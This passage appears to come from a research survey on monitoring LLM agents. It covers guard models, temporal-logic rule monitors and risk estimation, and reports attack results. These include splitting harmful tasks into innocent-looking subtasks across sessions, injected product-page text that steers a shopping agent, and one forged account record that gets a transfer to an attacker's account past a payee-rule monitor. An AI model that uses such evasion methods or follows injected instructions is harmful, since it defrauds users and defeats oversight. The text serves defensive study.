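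They conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks do not reliably carry over to long ones, though their own results are more mixed. A small classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results cut the success rate of the multi-turn injections from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3 and from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o, but 35.4% still succeeded on Llama-3.1. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful prompts, reduced the success rate of the attacks made of harmless-looking calls by 24 to 48 percentage points, depending on the agent, but did almost nothing against gradual persuasion. Spreading an attack over many turns therefore doesn't always defeat a check that looks for one bad item, because one of the turns may still contain something recognisable. These figures don't show how often either classifier would flag harmless text.

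### Users who split a request

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, present DeCompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as falsifying audit records or tampering with invoices. They gave each task to seven agents both as a single request and as a series of three to nine subtasks. They cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate someone using a different account each time. The agents could still find files and database entries left by earlier subtasks, but not the requests that led to them.

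Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split into parts, these agents refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases, and attack success rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was less cautious with whole tasks, and its attack success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

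Agents failed most of these split tasks because they made mistakes with the tools, not because they refused. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the logs and blame overthinking, so completing fewer tasks doesn't seem to be a sign of better judgement.

They also gave every subtask to three guard models, without the other subtasks or the original request. The guards labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless, and human reviewers agreed with at least 94% of the labels they checked. Most of the subtasks do look harmless in isolation, so the guards were not making an obvious mistake. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that judging subtasks separately can miss the harm they cause together.

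The experiment has two weaknesses. The model that split the tasks also disguised their harmful content, so the drop in refusals reflects disguise as well as splitting. The experiment also never gave a guard all the subtasks together, so it shows that judging them separately fails, but not that a guard with the full sequence would succeed.

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026) also turns single harmful tasks into sequences of requests, and reports that this makes agents substantially less safe. When Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on its split tasks, the agents refused 7.4% to 24.4% of them, compared with 1.8% to 6.2% on DeCompBench. They suggest that the agents refused less often on DeCompBench because its subtasks reveal less of the harmful goal.

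A monitor that tracks only one session would not have helped with DeCompBench, because the relevant history spans several sessions. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that even a record of each user's recent requests fails if the attacker uses several accounts or several models. They cite a real case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the operators of an espionage campaign divided a cyberattack into subtasks and spread them over many interactions with Claude Code.

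### Agents that drift without an attacker

In one of the attack types in *AgentLAB*, "objective drifting", an attacker causes the agent to drift from its user's goal. For example, text planted in product pages leads a shopping agent to favour a brand when its user asked for low prices. The attack worked in 92.2% of cases on Qwen-3 and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates don't measure how often agents lose track of a goal when nobody interferes.

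In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three benchmarks, with and without skills. A skill is a short set of written instructions for a type of task, which the agent looks up when it seems relevant. None of the skills contained anything malicious. On average, skills raised the success rate on ordinary tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by the same amount.

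In one example, a user asks a household robot to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognises the danger and refuses, but with them it microwaves the phone even though it still recognises the risk. Agents took an unsafe action in 53.4% of harmful runs with relevant skills, compared with 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, so longer input alone doesn't seem to explain the effect.

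The effect also grew unintentionally over time. On two of the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues put the skills through 100 rounds of revision, using feedback only from harmless tasks. Performance on harmless tasks improved by another 9.6 points, and the unsafe action rate on harmful requests rose by 4.9 points.

This is a kind of drift, since nobody attacked the agent or its skills. But the skills changed between runs, and a user still had to ask for the harmful action. None of these experiments measures the separate problem of an agent that starts with a harmless request and gradually goes wrong during one long run.

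### Guards that see earlier steps

Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard is a language model that reads the user's request, the pending call with all its arguments, a description of the tool and its effects, and up to 20 earlier steps. It doesn't see the skills or the agent's reasoning. If it blocks a call, the run ends. The results for agents with skills were:

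| Benchmark | Harmful runs with an unsafe action | Harmful tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household robot) | 86.7% → 44.0% | 52.7% → 28.7% | 70.3% → 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 30.7% → 6.9% | 13.9% → 2.0% | 79.0% → 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% → 20.0% | 55.4% → 3.1% | 60.0% → 52.3% |

The guard prevented a lot of harm but moderately disrupted ordinary tasks. It also missed a lot of harm, especially on the household tasks, where the agent still took an unsafe action on 44% of harmful requests. On LPS-Bench, it stopped nearly all harmful tasks from finishing, but one run in five still contained an unsafe action. In some of these runs, the guard may have missed the first unsafe step and caught a later one, which would be too late if the first step can't be undone. The guard might disrupt ordinary tasks less if the agent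 could try something else after a block.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the guard without the 20 earlier steps, so we can't attribute these results to those steps. The guard also reads the user's request, which is harmful in every harmful case, so a guard that saw only the request and the pending call might have done just as well.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests guards partway through recorded runs, across 12 categories of risk. The researchers made its more than 1,000 test cases by planting a risk at one step of a normal run. Some categories, such as hallucinated information or a mismatch with a tool's interface, need no attacker. Because the researchers planted these errors, the benchmark can't show how often agents make them. A risk planted at one step also differs from harm that accumulates over many steps.

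ATBench is another collection of labelled runs, and it includes risks that emerge over several steps. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three open guard models on both benchmarks and four others. They report macro-F1, the average of a guard's F1 scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The F1 score for "unsafe", for example, combines the share of unsafe runs the guard catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, a guard that gave every run the same label would score about 33 out of 100.

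| Guard | TraceSafe | ATBench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 34.7 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.6 | 38.9 | 66.3 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 44.7 | 63.3 | 92.7 |

AgentDoG is the only one of the three built to judge whole runs. It did very well on R-Judge, an older benchmark, and poorly on TraceSafe, so a good score on one set of runs is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another. Jiao and Anderson's own detector, which uses a model's internal states, scored up to 90.1 on TraceSafe after training on examples from it, but at most about 50 when they left TraceSafe out of the training data.

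These low scores may be due less to the length of the runs than it seems. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found guard accuracy on these runs correlates more with skill at handling structured data than with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). Some guards may therefore simply be bad at reading tool calls. *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, a blog post about the benchmark, reports that accuracy held up on longer runs. The post recommends giving guards the full history for this reason, but longer and shorter runs can differ in ways other than the amount of history.

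A guard can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. Jiao and Anderson selected pairs of TraceSafe runs with the same messages and final action. The runs differed only in the tool description, which lacked some information in the unsafe run. All three guards did no better than chance at identifying the unsafe run. In pairs where one run contained openly harmful content, they chose correctly more than 70% of the time.

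### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests whether a guard works better when it receives the earlier steps as well as the pending call. Li and colleagues remove the history from the attack, and Kothamasu and colleagues remove it from the agent, but neither varies the information a guard receives. Researchers could test this by running the same guard on the same runs with and without the earlier steps. They would need to include harmless runs, because otherwise a guard that blocks more of everything would look better.

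Demirkiran and Ernstberger come closest to measuring this. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guard to judge single steps from AgentDojo and AgentHarm, given the earlier steps, first with the user's request and then without it. Without the request, balanced accuracy (the average of the guard's accuracy on safe and unsafe steps) stayed at 98.3% on AgentDojo but fell from 83.1% to 79.0% on AgentHarm. This makes sense because the sign of an attack in AgentDojo is an injected instruction in the earlier steps, while in AgentHarm the request itself is malicious. The results suggest that a guard needs to see whichever part of the context contains the evidence. The obvious next test would be to keep the request and remove the earlier steps.

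The experiment by Pandey and colleagues doesn't fill this gap either, because it gave the models a second run for comparison rather than the earlier steps of the same run.

### How closely the tests resemble real use

Most of these experiments use simulated tools and invented data, often with one language model as the attacker and another as the judge. DeCompBench is more realistic than most because its agents use real software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, and programs check most outcomes. But its tasks are synthetic, and nearly half involve audit tampering or financial crime.

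Li and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a real file system and web browser. This time the attacker knew only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. On 32 matched tasks, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases with a planned chain of calls and 12.5% without one. Planning nearly tripled the success rate, although the sample is small. The 35.5% rate is far below the 90% or more in simulation, so the simulation result is best read as an upper bound for an attacker with inside knowledge.

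Benchmarks usually present a tool call as a record with a name and a list of arguments, whereas real coding agents mostly act by writing shell commands or Python. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the same calls in these forms, leaving the request, the history and the effect of each call unchanged. The verdicts of general-purpose frontier models hardly changed. But when the calls were written as shell commands, the false-alarm rates of four of the five specialised agent guards rose by 21 to 47 percentage points on AgentDojo. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless steps to blocking 29%.

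A guard that looks good on a benchmark could therefore be unusable with a coding agent. A parser of about forty lines fixed the problem for the commands in this test by turning them back into the original format, but it would not work on arbitrary code that an agent writes.

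## Rules that read the whole history of a run

Temporal logic is a standard notation for rules about the order of events. The rule that would separate the two banking runs, that the agent may pay only accounts found in earlier account data, fits on one line:

$$\square\, \forall p.\; \text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{known\_payee}(p)$$

The square means "at every step", and the black diamond means "at this step or an earlier one". The rule therefore allows a transfer to an account $p$ only if $p$ has appeared as a known payee at that step or earlier. Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular objects, such as the account $p$, and "metric" means that it can set time limits.

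### Checking a rule step by step

A monitor doesn't have to reread the log at every call, because the black diamond can be updated one step at a time:

$$\blacklozenge\varphi \text{ holds at step } i \iff \varphi \text{ holds at step } i \text{ or } \blacklozenge\varphi \text{ holds at step } i-1$$

For the payee rule, the monitor keeps a set of known accounts, adds to it whenever account data arrives, and looks for the recipient of each transfer in the set. A short run might go like this:

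| Step | Event | Known accounts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads an email that mentions account C | None | No transfer to check |
| 2 | The agent looks up past payments, to accounts A and B | A, B | No transfer to check |
| 3 | The agent sends money to A | A, B | Allowed |
| 4 | The agent sends money to C | A, B | Violation |

The rule counts only account data, so the email doesn't make C a known payee. The order of actions also matters. If the agent had paid A before looking up the past payments, the monitor would have flagged that transfer too.

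A separate program has to turn raw tool results into events such as $\text{known\_payee}(A)$, because the formula doesn't define a known payee. The monitor's verdicts are only as reliable as those events.

Speed doesn't seem to be a problem. Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitor called MonPoly, which processed at least 52,000 events per second in their tests and needed less than 15 MB of memory. Writing the rules is harder, and systems that enforce them on live agents differ a lot in who writes them.

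### Agent-C: developers write the rules

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for agents with a fixed job, such as customer service. Developers write its rules by hand. One rule requires the shop agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. Agent-C translates rules of this type into the form

$$\forall t.\; (T_t = P \land \phi_1) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t.\; (T_{t'} = P' \land \phi_2)$$

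where $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$. Here $P$ opens an order and $P'$ looks up a customer by email. The condition $\phi_1$ selects which calls to $P$ the rule covers, in this case all of them. The condition $\phi_2$ requires that the lookup succeeded and that the customer it returned owns the order. The developers of the tools supply small read-only functions that fetch facts such as ownership from the database.

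When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. If none could, it rejects the call. This also works for rules about future actions, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent can still close it later. If the agent stops without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. Agent-C therefore guarantees that a run obeys every rule only if the run ends normally.

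With open-weight models, Agent-C starts checking a call while the model is still writing it. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments one at a time, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes it and the model writes another, without processing the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C stops retrying and adds an error message to the prompt for the next step.

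This method needs the model's probabilities for each possible next token, which commercial providers don't fully expose. So for closed models, Agent-C resends the entire prompt after each rejected call, which makes it an ordinary checkpoint with automatic retries. The solver waits for a complete call in both versions, so the main advantage of working during generation is probably lower cost.

On the τ-bench customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised conformance to policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The perfect scores are expected if the rules capture the policy correctly, since Agent-C prevents any call that breaks the rules. The agents also completed more tasks within the policy, with the share rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the user wants something the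 policy forbids, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. Agent-C prevented the harm in all of them, whereas Claude without a guardrail caused harm in over 20% of the shop tasks.

### Sapien: a new policy for each request

A general assistant should be able to send money when the user asks for a refund, but not when the user asks for an inbox summary. *Sapien* therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model reads only the user's prompt and the tool descriptions, so instructions injected into an email can't influence the initial policy. It drafts the policy, checks it for common mistakes, and finalizes it without human review.

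The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, so it describes permitted sequences of calls the way a search pattern describes matching text. It can store the results of calls and use short Python functions to compare later arguments with them. For the prompt "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, then allows it to pay only Acme and only the amount on the invoice.

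Sapien compiles this expression into an automaton similar to Schneider's security automata, but with stored values. Sometimes a run fits the policy in more than one way, and Sapien keeps every possibility until a later call rules it out. In one example, a user wants an agent to forward an invoice from Acme to accounting and reply to a question from Bob. Each subtask consists of a search followed by an action, and the agent may interleave them. The policy leaves the search terms open, so Sapien can't immediately assign a search to a subtask:

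| Call | Possibilities that remain |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | This search is for the invoice, or for Bob's question |
| Search for "Acme" | The first search is for the invoice and the second for Bob's question, or the reverse |
| Forward email 9 to accounting | The second search is for the invoice, since only its result contains an Acme invoice |
| Reply to email 7 | The same, and the first search did return Bob's email |

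If no remaining possibility permits a call, Sapien blocks it and returns the condition that failed, so the agent can try something else.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", don't specify the actions in advance. The policy then permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves the remaining rules blank, and the policy-writing model fills them in after the list arrives. This is reasonable if the user trusts the list, but anyone who can edit the list can also expand what the agent is allowed to do. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model to answer.

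The security tests assume that an attacker fully controls the agent and has fooled every language model that reads untrusted text. They check whether any permitted sequence of calls reaches the attacker's goal. This is much stricter than counting how often an injection works. Across four models, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

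A much simpler policy, a list of allowed tools for each request, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8% of the AgentDojo attacks, so most of the protection there comes from withholding tools that the task doesn't need. The list ruled out only 32.4% on Toolathlon, where the attacks use the same tools as the task. Sapien's advantage comes from both its argument checks and its memory, and the tests don't separate their effects.

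More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as the content of a message the agent was supposed to send. A vague request also leads to a loose policy. Sapien can do little about a tool that runs arbitrary code, so the Toolathlon tests disabled the main Python tool and required the policies to restrict shell commands.

The policies rarely kept agents from completing ordinary tasks. With a policy, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate on Toolathlon. The average Toolathlon task took longer, at 679 seconds instead of 548, and the slowdown was worse for short tasks because writing the policy took up most of the time.

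### ActGov: history as a short list of records

A log can keep growing, which makes it hard to check in advance what a set of rules will permit. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the history to a fixed list of records, each with only a few possible values. One record shows whether an approval from an earlier step is still outstanding. Others show whether the target of a call is the intended one and where an argument came from.

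A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools and from logs. The logs show which rules are too strict because they block harmless tasks, and which are too loose because they let attacks succeed. Some rules limit each task to the tools and resources it needs. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out in response to injected content. A third group sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as when the origin of a tool call's argument is uncertain.

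Since the records have finitely many values, a solver can search all of them for a case in which the rules violate a safety requirement:

$$\exists r, v.\; \text{Domain}(r) \land \mathcal{P}(r,v) \land \neg A(r,v)$$

Here $r$ is a set of record values, $v$ is a verdict, $\mathcal{P}$ holds if the rules give that verdict, and $A$ is the safety requirement. If the solver finds such a case, the language model revises the rules. Once the solver finds none, administrators confirm the rules and ActGov freezes them. During a run, ActGov only has to fill in the records for each call and apply the rules.

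The solver checks the records against the rules, but it doesn't check whether the records describe the run correctly. ActGov computes some records directly from the log, but a language model produces others, including where an argument came from. If the model records that an account number came from the user when it came from an injected email, the rules may allow the payment. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by making the model choose from a fixed set of values, but the model still has to read the attacker's text.

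They tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring injected ones:

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% → 66.7% | 4.6% → 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.6% → 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% → 60.0% | 8.6% → 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% → 43.3% | 11.1% → 0.7% |

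On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack but reduced task completion by 4 to 14 percentage points. Agents with Progent completed at most 22% of the AgentDyn tasks, but this comparison favours ActGov because Zhang and colleagues had refined ActGov's rules over ten rounds, with human review, on half of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, while Progent has to write a policy from each request.

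The rules also didn't transfer. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10.0% of tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules made for AgentDyn. When they used the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attacks succeeded in either case, but the agent completed too few tasks to be of much use. Anyone who adds a new set of tools would probably have to repeat the whole process.

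### MENTOR: suggesting the next step

An agent can get stuck if a monitor only blocks its calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also suggests what to do next. It works from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Language models translate the manual into temporal rules and test the translation on invented runs. An algorithm then works out, for each point in the workflow, which calls would make compliance impossible and which would move the task forward.

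If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. A monitor can't force an agent to act, but MENTOR comes fairly close by stopping the agent from declaring itself finished until the booking is made, up to a limit on the number of calls.

Anand and colleagues measured the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five of five runs. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised this probability from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. On shop tasks, it raised it only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The translation of the manual may contain mistakes, and another language model has to interpret tool results written in ordinary prose. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't correct what the agent tells a customer.

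### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Writing rules for each agent, request or manual is a lot of work, so a few rules that suit any agent would be useful. Kekatos and colleagues tested five such rules. Each requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They replayed runs that the makers of three benchmarks had recorded, which shows which runs the rules would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

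| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs |
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

A monitor's benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises at least one alarm. With a rate of 29.3%, the rules could help select runs for a person to review, but they would interrupt far too much work if they blocked actions automatically. Their low detection rate on R-Judge is unsurprising, since most of the harmful cases in that dataset involve what a text says, such as unsafe advice.

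In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking involves moving money too. In the travel tasks, where agents rarely send money or data, the rules flagged 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

Across all of AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. A legitimate step in the user's own task could have triggered some of the early alarms, so the 52.4% may overstate how often attacks were detected early.

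The rules depend on a program that sorts tools into types by keywords in their names. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. It found those letters in `invite_user_to_slack`, so inviting someone to Slack counted as approval for everything that followed. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Why these rules ignored the history

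The generic rule for moving money raises an alarm when

$$\text{financial}(a) \land \neg \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(a)$$

If the log never contains an approval, the second condition is always true, and the rule flags every financial action, just as a simple keyword filter would. This is close to what happened in the tests, where approval calls appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six of the 483 STAC chains and two of the 571 R-Judge records.

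In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so a better search of the logs wouldn't help. STAC's users send 2.6 messages on average and some give permission, but only three chains contain it before the harmful step. In τ-bench, the policy requires agents to ask before changing anything, and users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Benchmarks can therefore include approvals if their tasks allow for them, but τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

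All three attack benchmarks also lack timestamps, so a rule with a time limit can check only the order of events. If the log is missing the earlier event too, such as the user's consent, the rule can check only the type of action. The poor precision of the five rules therefore reflects missing data in the benchmarks more than a weakness in temporal logic.

### The payee rule

The banking logs do contain account numbers, so Kekatos and colleagues could test the payee rule properly. They compared it with the generic rule for moving money, using GPT-4o's runs:

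| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any message or file sent without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms but missed about nine more attacks in every hundred. This seems a good trade, though the test included only 25 harmless banking runs, of which the generic rule flagged 11 and the payee rule flagged 6. GPT-4o's reduction of 20 percentage points was also unusually large, since the median across 22 models was 8. The payee rule could not increase false alarms for any model, because it can flag only transfers that the generic rule also flags.

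Replacing the two generic rules with the more specific ones, while keeping the other three, reduced the share of harmless runs flagged across all of AgentDojo from 29.0% to 24.2%. Detection fell slightly, from 69.9% to 69.4%. Using the run's history made two of the rules more precise, but the other three still flagged many harmless runs.

### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields:

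| Fields | What a monitor could check with them |
|---|---|
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who did what |
| `object`, `recipient` | Rules about a particular file or payee |
| `timestamp` | Time limits |
| `approval_id` | Whether someone approved this particular action |
| `session_id` | Whether a contact existed before the session began |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | What the action changed |
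| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from and how far to trust it |

The benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined record tools and actions, and some objects and recipients, but lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the states before and after an action, and trust domains. They say that recording all twelve fields would take little work because the harness has the information when it runs a tool. That is probably true of timestamps, but someone has to decide which sources belong to which trust domain. The approval field will also stay empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything.

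### Forged history

The simple payee rule treats an account as known if it appeared earlier in the run, formatted as an account record. An attacker may be able to imitate that format in text the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one forged record to each attack that the rules had flagged. The payee rule then let through 94.0% of the 403 banking runs, and the contact rule let through 99.0% of the 203 workspace runs. The forged record doesn't have to influence the agent's model, because it targets only the monitor.

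Accepting records only from tool results doesn't solve the problem. An email arrives as a tool result too, and the contact rule already had this restriction. The repair that worked was to accept a value only if it came back in response to a lookup that the agent had issued:

$$\text{known}(p) \leftrightarrow \bullet\,(\text{lookup}(t) \land \bigcirc\, \text{result}(t,p))$$

The filled circle means "at the previous step" and the open circle means "at the next step". An account $p$ therefore becomes known when the agent has just made lookup $t$ and the result of that lookup contains $p$. A forged record in an email fails this test, however closely it imitates the real format, because it isn't the result of any lookup.

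With this change, none of the forgeries worked, and detection and false alarms stayed exactly the same in these tests. The two versions of the rule therefore look equally good on logs without forged records, and only a test with an adversary can show the difference between them.

Kekatos and colleagues claim protection only against the forgeries they tried. An attacker who could fake a matching lookup, or compromise the tool that answers it, would still get through. They also propose requiring trusted contacts to predate the session, new payees to be explicitly confirmed, and each approval to apply to one exact payee and amount. They couldn't test these conditions because the benchmarks lack the necessary fields.

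A genuine lookup can also return an attacker's account. The payee rule treats past senders as known, so an attacker who once sent the user a small payment might qualify. Requiring contacts to predate the session wouldn't help if that payment came before the session, and the account would no longer count as new. Of the proposed conditions, only an approval for the exact payee and amount would reliably catch a transfer to this account.

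## Estimating risk as a run unfolds

Suppose a household robot starts boiling water for dinner, and then its user asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. A safety rule forbids the robot to be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A temporal rule can express this limit, but a monitor that only checks for violations will report nothing until the robot has been away too long. Blocking the robot's next action at that point won't turn off the stove. To help in time, a monitor has to estimate the risk of a bad outcome before any rule is broken.

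*ProbGuard*, first posted in 2025 and due to appear at a software engineering conference in October 2026, uses this example and calculates the estimate from recorded runs. A domain expert defines the unsafe situation and the predicates that describe it, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each moment of a run then becomes a list of true and false values, called an abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs moved from each abstract state to every other. In the stove example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, about 17%.

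These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Some moves may be possible but missing from the records, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible move:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s) = \frac{n_{ss'} + 1}{n_s + k_s}$$

Here $n_{ss'}$ is the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n_s$ is the number of moves out of $s$, and $k_s$ is the number of states that can follow $s$. If the runs left a state 20 times and three states can follow it, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4%, instead of zero.

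### A four-state example

Suppose the stove is on and the robot is either in the kitchen or briefly away. The run can end safely, with the stove off, or unsafely, after ten minutes away. With invented probabilities, the chain might look like this:

| Current state | In kitchen next | Briefly away next | Stove off (safe end) | Away ten minutes (unsafe end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In kitchen, stove on | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
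| Briefly away, stove on | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Let $x$ be the probability of a safe end from the kitchen, and $y$ the probability from briefly away. Each is the average of the probabilities for the next states, weighted by how likely those states are:

$$x = 0.6x + 0.1y + 0.3, \qquad y = 0.4x + 0.5y$$

Substituting $y = 0.8x$ from the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.9375$ and $y = 0.75$. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.9 it warns as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.7, it first warns when the ten minutes are already up.

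The chain contains no value between 0.75 and 0.9375, so every threshold in that range has the same effect. ProbGuard can calculate the values in advance and look them up during a run, which takes less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. At runtime it therefore checks the current state against a list of dangerous states that comes from data instead of from a rule's author. The history of the run affects this check only to the extent that the predicates record it.

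The state can also include deadlines. ProbGuard does this for the rule that a car must set off within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. It adds a countdown of 100 steps and treats the state as unsafe when the countdown reaches zero.

### Results for cars and household robots

The researchers first tried ProbGuard on the Apollo driving simulator, whose driver combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no LLM. They learned a chain from 30 runs for each of seven scenarios that end in a traffic violation or collision. They also measured false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios:

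| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The abstract reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but at the threshold that produced this figure, ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. Only the 0.3 threshold was usable. There, ProbGuard warned before every violation, which the paper counts as a 100% detection rate, but one warning came a hundredth of a second before the violation and another a third of a second before. ProbGuard needs about a tenth of a second to compute its estimate, so the shortest warning would arrive after the violation.

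The second test used an LLM agent, GPT-4o mini, on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, again with 30 recorded runs per task. In one mode, ProbGuard stops the run when the estimate falls below the threshold. In the other, it adds the rule, the current state and the risky move to the agent's prompt as an alert, and the agent decides what to do.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
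|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Alert the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold removed nearly all the harm, but also nearly all the usefulness. Without a monitor, the rates of unsafe runs and safe completions add up to 100%, so each run seems to have been one or the other. If so, the strictest setting prevented harm in 38% of runs and stopped another 49% that would have finished safely. This is better than stopping runs at random, which would have reduced both rates in the same proportion, but the estimates don't separate good runs from bad ones very well.

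Alerting the agent worked much better than stopping the run. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did with stopping at a threshold of 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. A false alarm does less harm if the agent can read it and carry on.

### Adding up weak evidence

A Markov chain estimates risk from the run's current state alone, so its estimate doesn't rise when many small oddities accumulate without changing that state. A sequential test, a statistical test that can be repeated after each new observation, keeps a running total of such evidence.

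Suppose a guard gives each step a score, and a certain mildly suspicious score is 1.5 times as likely in a run that ends badly as in one that ends well. One such score means little. If ten occur in a row, and the scores are independent once we know how the run ends, the ratios multiply:

$$1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

If each step multiplies the risk score by 1.5 and the alarm level is 50, no single step is enough to trigger the alarm. The score is still only 38.4 after nine steps, but it passes 50 on the tenth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step adds 0.405 and the alarm level becomes 3.91.

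Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to agents. Their test predicts whether the agent's final answer will be correct, not whether the run is safe, but the same mathematics would work for safety. After each step $t$, they compare how likely the scores so far are in unsuccessful and successful runs:

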